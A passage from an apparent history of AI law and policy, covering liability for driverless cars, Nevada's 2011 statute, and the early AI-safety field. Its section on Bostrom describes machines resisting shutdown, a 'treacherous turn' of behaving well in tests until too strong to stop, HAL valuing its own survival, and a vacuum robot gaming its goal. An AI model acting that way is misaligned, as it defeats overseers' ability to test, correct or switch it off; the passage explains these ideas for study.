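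Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation, because countries had successfully regulated many other technologies and an arms race over AGI seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. The danger of an arms race is more a reason to want regulation than to expect it to work. They thought regulation was unlikely in the near future as long as most academics did not take the threat seriously.

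They more firmly rejected giving up the technology, because they knew of no case in which people had permanently abandoned one with so many uses. Advocates cited Japan's renunciation of firearms in the 1600s, but Japan had taken them up again by the Second World War. The West gave up the pesticide DDT, but DDT had reasonable substitutes. One writer, Anthony Berglas, had wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but no longer thought this could work. Yampolskiy had also moved far from his talk of complete bans in 2011.

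None of the five groups consists of rules that would make developers pay for damage. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited even the lawyers in their discussion of regulation for other proposals, Posner for a review board and McGinnis for research grants.

### Doubts on LessWrong

People who already took the danger seriously were unsure whether governments could do anything about it. In September 2013 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, asked how well policy makers would handle the invention of AGI. The same year, someone started a thread called *AI Policy?* on LessWrong, the forum that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing, and asked whether any policy to improve humanity's chances was worth lobbying for.

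The person who started the thread expected little from government in the short term, because human-level AI seemed a long way off, which made it hard to write good policy or persuade anyone to care. Later on, the United States government might be able to do a great deal. If it became convinced that a private project was dangerous, it could probably shut the project down on national security grounds, though large companies might lobby against this or move their work abroad. The post ended by warning that it was risky for people worried about AI to ignore the government.

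Several replies were more pessimistic. One commenter argued that anyone reasonably bright could learn to program on a $35 computer, so governments could not stop people from doing AI research in secret. Another answered that some software needs a large team, and large teams are bad at keeping secrets. A third compared planning for the American government in the AI era to asking ancient Rome for a policy on nuclear weapons, because the government might no longer exist by then. Someone else pointed out that people could not measure the effect of political campaigning even in the short run.

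The only specific law anyone discussed at length was a tax on financial transactions, based on the science-fiction writer David Brin's idea that high-speed trading programs might develop into an AI indifferent to people. Others thought this very unlikely, or objected that slower trading would encourage firms to build cleverer programs.

A few anonymous comments are weak evidence about a whole community, but they show that some people who doubted regulation did not dismiss the risk. One commenter suggested tackling problems in roughly the order they would arise, adjusted for likelihood and severity. The commenter saw little point in writing rules for a superintelligence in the 2050s if some country was going to hand its nuclear weapons to a much stupider machine in the 2020s.

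## 2010–2015: driverless cars and the law of product liability

Lawyers and policy institutes became interested in AI because of machines that could already injure people. In October 2010 the *New York Times* reported that Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads in California, with a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. People who disagreed about superintelligence could agree that such a car might one day hit someone. The law already had rules for deciding who pays for injuries, and much of the legal writing of the next five years was about whether those rules would work for driverless cars.

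### Robots as products

In 2010 two British research councils, which distribute public money for engineering and for the humanities, held a joint workshop that drafted five rules for robotics. The group put them online in 2011, though they reached a journal only with Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*. The fourteen authors included roboticists, the law professor Lilian Edwards, and Blay Whitby, whose 1996 book had been one of the few to treat the law and ethics of AI together. Another author, Winfield (2011), posted the principles on his blog. They run roughly as follows:

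1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
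4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. They should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines.
5. Every robot should have an identifiable person who is legally responsible for it.

The British group's principles were for the people who design, build and use robots, as Winfield explained in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Alan Winfield (ROB0070)*, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws were orders for the robots themselves. The principles do not allow for the artificial moral agent that some machine ethicists hoped to build. Yampolskiy would also compare AI systems to products, but because he feared what an autonomous machine might do, while the British group was writing about ordinary robots.

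Winfield called the principles a first draft and a negotiated compromise, which may explain the exception for national security. The commentary in *Principles of Robotics* (2016) compares robots to knives, which can spread butter or stab people, and describes the ban on robot weapons as essential for civil society to accept robots as safe. The exception still allows armies, the most likely buyers of such weapons, to order them.

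The principles also do not settle which person should be responsible, or under what rule. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, pointed out that a robot's safety depends on its task, and that the exact task may be hard to identify when the robot is part of a larger system of people and machines. For the same reason, it may be hard to say who was at fault in an accident.

### Nevada defines artificial intelligence

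Nevada was the first American state to pass a law on driverless cars. The Assembly approved Assembly Bill 511 by 36 votes to 6 on 30 May 2011, and the Senate approved it by 20 to 1 a week later (Nevada Legislature, 2011). The bill became law on 17 June (LegiScan, *NV AB511*, 2011).

Nevada's law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write the detailed rules. According to the text in *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law* (Blackman, 2012), these had to include minimum safety standards and provision for testing, which the department was to restrict to specified areas. This was ex ante regulation of AI, of a kind that many people who worried about superintelligence thought impractical. It was practical here because a car on a public road is easy to find, unlike a programmer working in private.

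Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.020* (2011) defines artificial intelligence as using computers and associated devices to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Read literally, this covers a telephone answering system. Nevada's legislators defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". Stanford CIS (2011), the university's Center for Internet and Society, welcomed the bill while it was still in committee but questioned this definition.

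The department later narrowed the definition of an autonomous car. Under the Nevada Legislature's *R084 11A*, a car with emergency braking, adaptive cruise control or parking assistance does not count as autonomous unless it can carry out all the mechanical operations of driving by itself. The boundary between narrow AI and AGI had troubled Goertzel and Pitt, but officials could draw a workable line for cars by listing features that were not enough to make a car autonomous.

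Google had lobbied for Nevada's 2011 law, which regulated who could put a driverless car on the road and left accidents largely to the courts. *Notes on Autonomous Cars*, a LessWrong post, quotes a 2012 press report that trial lawyers, insurers, carmakers and software engineers were lining up to lobby in California, and another that most states neither permitted nor prohibited the cars. In 2013 Nevada added some protection for carmakers whose vehicles somebody else had converted to drive themselves, and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) allowed fully autonomous cars to carry passengers commercially.

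### Mrs Arnold crosses the street

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, took an accident from a 1957 Louisiana case and asked how the case would be decided if the car had driven itself. Mr Reuther was turning left in New Orleans when Mrs Arnold hurried into Canal Street without looking, and his car hit her. She admitted that she had been careless but argued that he had the last clear chance to avoid the collision. The court disagreed, holding that a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a fraction of a second to react.

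At 20 miles an hour, the speed Vladeck suggests, a car covers about 29 feet a second. If Mrs Arnold was 15 feet away when she stepped out, the car would have reached her in about half a second, before most drivers could touch the brake. A computer can brake almost at once. Vladeck therefore expected courts to compare the car with other driverless cars and with its maker's specification, and no longer with a reasonable person.

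To win in negligence, Mrs Arnold must prove that somebody's carelessness caused her injury. If Mr Reuther was only a passenger, it would be hard to prove that he was careless. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, thought an owner might share the blame for using the system in weather the manual warned against, or for failing to use an override, but neither happened here. She would have to find carelessness inside the company, such as a skipped test or a known fault that it ignored, and most of the evidence would be in the company's code and records.

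Her own carelessness would count against her too, though most American states would now reduce her damages in proportion to it. If a jury put her loss at $2 million and found her 40% responsible, she would receive $1.2 million.

A design-defect claim concerns the car and not the conduct of the people who made it. Courts in some states ask whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Vladeck thought this could go either way. Publicity about cars that never crash might lead jurors to expect a great deal, but makers could lower those expectations, and few people have any settled idea of how quickly a driverless car should stop. The other test requires her to point to a reasonable alternative design. Vladeck gives two versions of the facts:

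- **The car falls below the industry's standard.** Other driverless cars can avoid a person they detect 12 feet away. This one could have detected Mrs Arnold at 15 feet and still hit her. She would probably win under either test, because the rest of the industry has already shown that the better design is affordable.
- **The car is about as good as the others.** The industry's standard is 15 feet, and the car detected her only at 12. She would need an engineer to show that a better design was feasible and an economist to show that it was worth the money, and the company would bring experts of its own.

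In the second version, the car would have to decelerate at about 1.1 times gravity to stop in 12 feet from 20 miles an hour. Ordinary tyres usually can't manage that, so better brakes would not have saved her. The alternative design would have to be software that recognises sooner that a pedestrian is about to step out.

### The price of a software fix

Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 of these cars, and better software for recognising pedestrians would cost $5 million to write and test, or $50 per car. Without it, five of the cars will at some point hit a pedestrian whom the new software would have saved, with an average loss of $2 million. The expected harm avoided is $10 million, or $100 per car. In Learned Hand's terms,

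*B* = $50 < *P* × *L* = (5/100,000) × $2,000,000 = $100,

so the company should have made the fix.

The answer changes if the company has sold only 10,000 cars. The fix still costs $5 million, or $500 per car, while the expected harm is still $100 per car. A stronger kettle handle costs about the same for every kettle, but software costs almost nothing to copy, so a large company may have to make a fix that would be unreasonable for a small one.

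More cautious software may also brake for shadows and plastic bags, causing rear-end collisions. If the fix caused 40 additional collisions at $50,000 each, its net benefit would be $8 million and it would still be worth making. With 150 additional collisions, the net benefit would be $2.5 million, less than the cost of the fix. Mrs Arnold's lawyers would therefore have to address hypothetical accidents involving people outside the case.

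Her case would be much easier if a laser sensor had failed before the crash. She would need to show only that the sensor did not meet the maker's specification and that this contributed to the accident. Failure to meet the specification is a manufacturing defect, like the kettle's cracked handle, and liability for it is strict. Marchant and Lindor expected few such cases, because manufacturers can produce critical components with low error rates.

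### Safer cars, more lawsuits

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, took part in a 2012 symposium on driverless cars and then wrote an article about them with Rachel Lindor, according to ASU News (*Marchant article on autonomous vehicles published in Law Review*). They argued that driverless cars could reduce accidents but still cost manufacturers more in damages, because responsibility would move from drivers to manufacturers.

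Marchant and Lindor cited a federal survey of 5,471 crashes in which the driver was the main cause of 5,096 and the vehicle of only 130. If driverless cars prevented nine in ten crashes, about 547 would remain. If courts blamed the car for four-fifths of those, makers would be liable for about 438 crashes instead of 130. If courts blamed the car every time, the cars would have to prevent nearly 98% of crashes to bring that number down to 130. The survey did not measure legal liability, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that even much safer cars might leave makers liable for more crashes. Makers could raise their prices to cover the cost, but Marchant and Lindor doubted that buyers would pay enough, since people tend to undervalue products that reduce future risks.

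Marchant and Lindor thought a company could seldom defend itself by proving that its car was safer than a human driver, because the plaintiff's expert would compare the car with a slightly better version of itself. Engineers cannot foresee everything a car will meet on the road, and most accidents would come from situations they had missed. After the accident, the missing precaution is obvious. In the example above, a jury should compare $50 with an expected loss of $100, but it may instead compare $50 with the $2 million injury of the woman in front of it.

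Marchant and Lindor supported this with cases about other products. A jury awarded $18.5 million against General Motors over passenger airbags that did not open, even though the law did not yet require such airbags. In another case, General Motors argued that its pickup trucks, which had fuel tanks outside the frame, were as safe overall as most vehicles, but the jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages. They do not mention that a Georgia appeals court overturned that verdict in 1994. Their examples show that a safety record may fail to persuade a jury, but not how often that happens. They also cited psychological research on "betrayal aversion", people's strong reaction when a device meant to protect them injures them instead.

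Marchant and Lindor considered having owners accept the risk in writing, but that would not bind a pedestrian like Mrs Arnold. Congress could limit liability, as it had for nuclear power in 1957 and childhood vaccines in 1986, or federal safety standards could displace lawsuits under state law. They admitted that any such protection would weaken the makers' incentive to keep improving their cars, but thought it might be better to have imperfect driverless cars sooner, if these were safer than the cars already on the road. Eight years later, Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, still concluded that manufacturers were right to worry.

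### Accidents that nobody can explain

Vladeck thought existing law would handle most crashes, including many whose exact cause remained unknown, because courts can infer that a product is defective when similar failures keep happening. Toyota, for example, had received some 60,000 complaints about cars that accelerated suddenly. Engineers could not identify a specific defect, but an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in one case and the company moved to settle hundreds of others.

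Vladeck was more concerned about rare failures that fit no pattern. In his last version of the accident, the car is programmed to avoid hitting a person above all else, if necessary by steering into a brick wall, a crash its passengers would probably survive. Although no component has failed, the car brakes gently instead, misses the wall and hits Mrs Arnold. Vladeck expected her to have great difficulty proving a design defect, partly because jurors might find the car's action sensible.

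For such cases he proposed strict liability, with no need to prove a defect. He gave four reasons: an innocent victim should not bear the loss; the companies can spread it through their prices; litigation over complex machines wastes money that could go to the injured; and a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an unpredictable one. The traditional ground for strict liability is unusual danger, but he did not rely on it because he expected driverless cars to be safer than the cars they replaced.

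That left the question of which company should pay. The carmaker sells the finished product, but other firms may have supplied the sensors and the code. If nobody knows the cause, the carmaker has no grounds for recovering anything from them. Vladeck suggested adapting "common enterprise" liability, which the Federal Trade Commission uses against groups of related companies engaged in fraud. Everyone who had helped to design, program and build the car would be jointly and severally liable. If Mrs Arnold's loss were $2 million, she could collect all of it from any one of them without knowing whether the sensor, the software or the brakes had failed.

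Vladeck acknowledged that this would stretch the doctrine a long way. It normally applies to firms that share control, offices or money, and that have done something wrong. Under the proposal, a small sensor company might have to pay for an accident caused by another firm's code, and there is no formula for dividing the cost afterwards. The proposal might also apply to very few accidents, and Vladeck conceded that there could turn out to be no truly inexplicable crashes. His own example may not be one, because a car that disobeys its most important instruction looks defective to most people, even if every part works.

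Vladeck's alternative was to let the victim sue the car. The law would treat the car as a person, as it does a corporation, and require it to carry insurance, perhaps with a switch that disabled it if the policy lapsed. People would still have to pay the premiums, so the idea is less radical than it sounds. Vladeck credited Lawrence Solum as the first to suggest legal personhood for machines. McGinnis had singled out Solum's 1992 article on AI trustees.

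### Leave the law alone, or add an agency

F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, thought such changes unnecessary. He presented an early version of his work in April 2012 at We Robot, a new conference on robots and the law. According to Blackman's notes, *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From “Sophisticated Robots”* (2012), robots working together might cause injuries through behaviour that nobody had designed into any of them, and victims would struggle to prove a defect or divide the fault among suppliers. In his 2014 article, Hubbard nevertheless concluded that the existing mix of liability and regulation balanced safety against innovation reasonably well, and he rejected proposals for fundamental change.

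John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reached a similar conclusion the same year in Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*. He accepted that the cars would raise complex new questions but saw no reason to think courts would fail to resolve them. He opposed broad new laws to shield manufacturers because he thought liability gave them a strong incentive to make their products safe. Marchant and Lindor had described liability as a possible barrier to the cars' introduction. None of the three had much evidence, because there were no reported injury suits over driverless cars when Marchant and Lindor wrote. The first pedestrian death came in 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman in Arizona.

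RAND, an American research institute, was more worried about delaying driverless cars. In its 2014 guide for policymakers, James Anderson and colleagues recommended allowing them once they were safer than the average human driver. They suggested that courts weigh the technology's wider benefits when deciding whether a design was reasonable, and they discussed federal limits on lawsuits and government support for insurance.

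The disagreement was partly about whether to compare the car with the average driver or with a safer design. Villasenor put American road deaths in 2012 at over 33,000. If every car drove itself and was 10% safer than the average driver, about 3,300 fewer people would die each year, a clear success by RAND's standard. Nearly 30,000 would still die, and in many of those cases a lawyer could point to an improvement that might have saved the victim. Both comparisons are reasonable. Comparing the car with the average driver helps a regulator decide whether to allow it, while comparing it with a safer design gives companies a reason to keep improving it.

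Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worried more about who in government would understand the machines. In 2011 he had proposed giving some robot makers limited immunity from lawsuits, partly because it can be extremely hard to tell whether software or hardware caused an accident. In a 2014 paper for Brookings he called for a federal robotics commission, which would mainly advise other agencies, legislators and courts and would not begin as a powerful regulator. Calo noted that the Department of Transportation had needed NASA's help to investigate sudden acceleration in Toyotas. Such a commission could help a court judge whether Mrs Arnold's proposed software was feasible, but would not decide who paid her.

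RoboLaw, a legal research project funded by the European Union, published guidelines in September 2014 that dealt separately with driverless cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. For cars, its researchers feared that product liability might discourage manufacturers from introducing the technology even when it would save lives. They suggested separating compensation for victims, which insurance could provide, from efforts to make manufacturers careful. The European Parliament later drew on their work.

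By the end of the decade some American scholars wanted to go further than Hubbard or Villasenor. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes two law professors' proposal for a system modelled on workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of who was at fault. This would avoid most of the argument about Mrs Arnold's 12 feet, though somebody would still have to decide which accidents the system covered.

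### Bostrom in the footnotes

These lawyers mostly wrote about accidents that courts could handle one at a time. Marchant and Lindor did not mention superintelligence or existential risk. They cited Wendell Wallach, co-author of *Moral Machines*, on the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many components interact. They also cited the philosopher Robert Sparrow's paper on killer robots for the point that a machine may act on what it has taught itself. They drew on both for practical observations about fault, but did not discuss how to build a moral machine.

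Vladeck opened with HAL, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and his footnotes cite several of Bostrom's works, including the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* and a 2012 paper on the goals of superintelligent machines. Vladeck observed that HAL put its own survival above human life, though its makers had not programmed it to value survival. This is close to Omohundro's argument about basic drives. Vladeck used the example to show that an autonomous machine might stop being anyone's agent, and that the rule making employers liable for their employees would then no longer apply.

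Vladeck was less careful about the evidence. In one footnote he reported "emerging evidence" that intelligent machines can learn to break rules to preserve themselves, but the first source he cited, Bostrom's paper, is a theoretical argument. He also cited a *New York Times* article about the AAAI panel, whose members were largely sceptical of an intelligence explosion. He did not need the claim, because his legal problem required only that a car could learn to act in ways its programmers had not determined in advance. He set aside the "singularity", the hypothetical moment when machines surpass human intelligence, and said that the first driverless cars would probably not reach it.

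He asked who should compensate the families of HAL's victims, but did not consider a machine that killed everyone. Researchers concerned with catastrophe later took up the subject of liability too. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology* covers both existing robots and those that people might build in the distant future.

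## 2014–2016: AI safety becomes a research field

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and was on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books by August. Most of its ideas had already appeared in papers by Good, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom himself, but few people outside a small circle had read them. An international conference, an open letter with thousands of signatures and a grant programme worth about $7 million followed within a year. People who wrote about legal liability were involved in all three.

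### Three ideas in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The reasoning is short:

1. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. Skill at finding means does not settle which ends to pursue. With a small change to its code, a chess program that plays well to win could play just as skilfully to lose.
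3. Nobody can therefore conclude that a machine has humane goals from the fact that it is very intelligent.

Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understood morality would want to act on it. Bostrom replied that a machine could still be extremely good at planning without that understanding. His thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't cover which goals engineers are likely to produce, so it cannot show on its own that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

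Instrumental convergence, which develops Omohundro's account of basic drives, is the claim that machines with very different final goals would have the same intermediate goals. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The machine would have a reason to acquire more computing hardware, in the extreme case by turning the whole Earth into it. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, as Omohundro had argued for nearly any goal. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi would have the same reasons, so people can predict something about a machine's behavior without knowing its final goal.

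To cause a catastrophe, the machine must also be able to achieve its goals despite human resistance. Bostrom thought that AI would probably advance quickly from human level to superintelligence, and that the first system to do so might then be too far ahead for anyone to stop. Hanson disagreed on this point, as he expected many machines to advance together.

The control problem is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what its builders want. Bostrom treated it as a principal–agent problem, which is what economists and lawyers call the difficulty of getting an agent, such as an employee, to serve the employer's interests. An employer can watch the employee, offer a bonus or go to court, but none of these would work reliably on something much cleverer than the employer. Bostrom sorted the remaining options into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for example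 by sealing it off from the world or installing tripwires that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. Motivation selection shapes its goals. Builders might specify them directly, keep them very modest, or have the machine work out what people would want on reflection. Like Yampolskiy and Fox, Bostrom thought confinement could only be temporary.

He also warned of a "treacherous turn". A weak machine with goals its makers would dislike has a reason to behave well until it is too strong for them to stop, so good behaviour in tests may prove little. How little depends on how well the machine can hide its goals. Suppose its makers think there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and that a safe machine would pass every test. If a dangerous machine would pass every test too, then 100 passes leave the probability at 10%. If a dangerous machine gives itself away in 1% of tests, it has only a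 37% chance of passing all 100, and the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9) ≈ 4%.

In 2014 nobody had a machine on which to measure that 1%.

### Musk asks for oversight

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October, while taking questions at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. He said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", which he thought might be needed both nationally and internationally to make sure that people did not do something very foolish.

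The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* has the same wording, but The Register (2014) quotes Musk as saying that "increasingly scientists think" there should be oversight. That would have been a claim about scientific opinion, and there was little evidence for it. The first version, a tentative personal opinion, is probably right, since two transcripts agree on it. Musk did not explain what a regulator should do, and in these reports he did not mention licences or liability.

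The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. In 2014 Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Boston with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Within a year, this volunteer organisation had done more than any older group to bring mainstream AI researchers into the discussion of AI safety.

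### The Puerto Rico conference

The institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with money and help from Tallinn and the Cambridge centre. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names nearly 80 people in the group photograph. They include Stuart Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the largely sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09, spoke alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

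Other participants came from the older debates on ethics, including Wendell Wallach; James Moor, whose "full ethical agents" Yampolskiy had rejected; and Margaret Boden, who helped develop the British principles of robotics. Yampolskiy is not in the photograph.

One session dealt with the economy. Its speakers were Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who had estimated how many jobs computers might take over. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Robin Hanson joined the panel.

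The last morning covered law and ethics. The speakers were David Vladeck, who the year before had used the example of Mrs Arnold in the path of a driverless car, the psychologist Joshua Greene, and Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons. Ryan Calo and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, were on the panel. The organisers asked them who should be liable for harm, and how legislation could best protect both the AI industry and consumers. Echoing Marchant and Lindor's worry, the organisers also joked that carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes if driverless cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States.

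No journalists attended, and the organisers applied the Chatham House Rule. The rule normally lets people repeat what they heard if they don't identify the speaker, but the institute described a stricter version, under which nobody would share anyone's talk or statements without permission. Most speakers later posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), but the programme has no slides from Vladeck. There is therefore little public record of one of the first talks by a leading scholar of robot liability to the people who feared superintelligence.

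The conference papers also show that in January 2015 the term "AI safety" still referred to a small group with its own concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the booklet of participants' biographies, lists "AI safety" among the subjects for which Bostrom is known. The Future of Humanity Institute, reporting on the event, listed "AI safety researchers" separately from AI researchers in universities and industry.

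### The open letter and its legal questions

The institute published its open letter on 12 January. According to CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, the signatories included Stephen Hawking, Musk, Peter Norvig of Google, the founders of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The four-paragraph letter mainly called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Tegmark wanted a text that could be signed both by people who feared superintelligence and by people who thought the press was exaggerating the danger. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. Because the letter was meant for both groups, the signatures are weak evidence that researchers shared Bostrom's fears, though they are good evidence that researchers wanted this kind of work.

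The substance was in an attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Calo, a specialist in robot law, and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser, a leading advocate of Friendly AI, both commented on drafts.

Its part on law and ethics consists almost entirely of questions:

- **Liability and vehicles.** Which legal framework would best secure the safety benefits of driverless cars and drones? Should existing internet law cover AI, or does AI need separate treatment? The joke about lawsuits returns here with about 40,000 deaths a year, which was too high for the time. Russell and colleagues also mentioned Calo's proposal for a federal robotics commission as one way to bring expertise into government.
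- **Machine ethics.** How should a car weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property? Should national standards settle this?
- **Weapons.** Can autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war? If governments ban them, can anyone define "autonomy" precisely enough and enforce the ban?
- **Privacy and professional duties.** How should the right to privacy limit what AI systems infer from cameras, phone calls and emails? What part should computer scientists play in the law and ethics of AI?
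- **Policy in general.** Which policies are worth studying, and how should people judge them?

Learned Hand's formula can be applied to the question about cars. Suppose a manoeuvre avoids $5,000 of damage to a parked van but carries a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. If a court values a life at $10 million, the expected harm is $100, so the formula favours the manoeuvre. A driver who made that choice in half a second would probably never have to explain it, but a company whose engineers wrote it down in advance might have to defend it to a jury.

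The wording on autonomous weapons changed within the year. In January, Russell and colleagues asked how armies should fit these weapons into the chain of command so that "responsibility and liability be distributed". In the published article, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) asked instead how to keep responsibility and liability attached to "specific human actors". This is close to the British principle that every robot should have an identifiable person legally responsible for it. The Future of Life Institute (2015) published a separate open letter, signed by over 20,000 people, calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. There was still no treaty in September 2026, when government ministers and United Nations officials called for negotiations to begin that November, according to the institute.

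Russell and colleagues suggested judging a policy by whether anyone can verify compliance and enforce it, how much it reduces risk, whether it avoids stifling useful technology, how likely governments are to adopt it, and how well it adapts to change. McGinnis's case against banning AI research was based on problems with verification and enforcement. Liability does better on both, but it is worse at reducing risk when the harm is too great for the developer to pay for. Russell and colleagues did not compare policies in this way or recommend a liability rule.

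They also put all these legal questions in the half of the document on short-term priorities. The long-term half, on machines that surpass people at most mental tasks, is about technical research, and law appears in it mainly as an example of something hard to program. Russell and colleagues thought nobody could yet turn an entire body of law into a machine's goals, and that a literal version would work badly because legislators expect courts to interpret their words flexibly. This is a serious difficulty for Yampolskiy's early request for machines that are "law abiding".

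### Building the right system

The technical part sorts AI system failures into four kinds. A system may not meet its specification (verification), it may meet the specification but still behave in unwanted ways (validity), it may be open to attack (security), or its engineers may be unable to correct it once it is running (control).

Verification and validity correspond to two kinds of product defect in American law. Verification can prove that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then a machine's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A machine that breaks this guarantee resembles a product with a manufacturing defect, such as the kettle with a cracked handle, because it departs from its maker's plan. But a machine can satisfy ψ and still do harm if ψ was a bad requirement. This is a design defect, like the kettle lid that falls open. Russell and colleagues used an example from Russell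 and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. It can score very well by repeatedly emptying its dust container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Its goal should have been a clean floor.

No proof can rule out this kind of error, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. φ can also be false. For example, a proof that assumes dry asphalt doesn't show that a car will stop in time on ice.

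### Musk's ten million dollars

Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the institute on 15 January. He said that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" and that he agreed. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) invited applications from economics, law, ethics and policy as well as AI. Nearly 300 teams applied, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The institute announced 37 winners on 1 July.

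The first round of grants used $6 million of Musk's gift, and the rest was for later rounds. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project backed by the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 because it thought too many good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. This brought the total to about $7.2 million. The Future of Life Institute announced "about $7 million", but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million.

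Most of the money went to computer science, but the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes several projects on law and policy:

- Bostrom received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a centre run by Oxford and Cambridge to study AI policy.
- Wallach received $180,000 for work on the control of autonomous machines and responsible innovation.
- Roff studied how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control". Her grant was $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.
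- Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, studied liability.
- Seth Baum modelled the steps by which people might build a superintelligence, and how far government safety requirements would help.
- Michael Wellman simulated trading programs to find market rules that would prevent crashes.

Open Philanthropy saw some risk that attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation, though it expected the grants to reduce that risk on balance. It was also uneasy that deep learning was somewhat under-represented in AI safety's first large round of funding. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, was behind most of the recent progress in AI and would soon become the most important technology for the field. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had discouraged some leading laboratories.

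### Asaro's liability problem

Asaro's grant was worth $116,974, according to Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*. He told the reporter that AI systems would be "largely indifferent to us" but could still do great harm if people designed them badly. The Singularity Institute had made the same point about superintelligence, but Asaro planned to apply it to personal shopping assistants and driverless cars. The New School's *Peter Asaro Wins Grant to ‘Regulate Robots’* calls his project "Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents".

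The first result was a short paper, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016), on how the law can go on holding people liable for machines that act more and more on their own. Asaro thought the problem arose when two features of such machines occurred together.

One problem is that AI systems can be unpredictable, while product liability depends heavily on what the maker could have foreseen. Courts ask whether the company knew of the danger, whether a reasonable person would have seen it, or whether normal industry practice would have revealed it. Engineers can test a system that stops learning before it goes on sale, but the behaviour of a system that keeps learning afterwards depends on data its designers have never seen.

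The other is that the machine acts but cannot be a defendant. Someone who uses a hammer as a weapon is legally responsible for the harm, but when an autonomous machine causes harm, there may be no such person. Asaro mentioned an art project in which a shopping program bought illegal goods online, apparently without anyone choosing them.

Asaro then found fault with each existing remedy. Joint and several liability lets victims collect from the richest company involved, but he expected such companies to prevent customers from modifying their products, which would hurt hobbyists and open-source developers. Strict liability already requires people who keep tigers to pay for any damage the animals do. Some writers had suggested treating certain robots as wild animals and others as pets, but Asaro doubted that anyone could tell whether a learning machine would stay tame. He also feared that strict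 liability would slow the adoption of useful products. Insurance works only if insurers can estimate the risk, and he noted that it might be inadequate for catastrophes.

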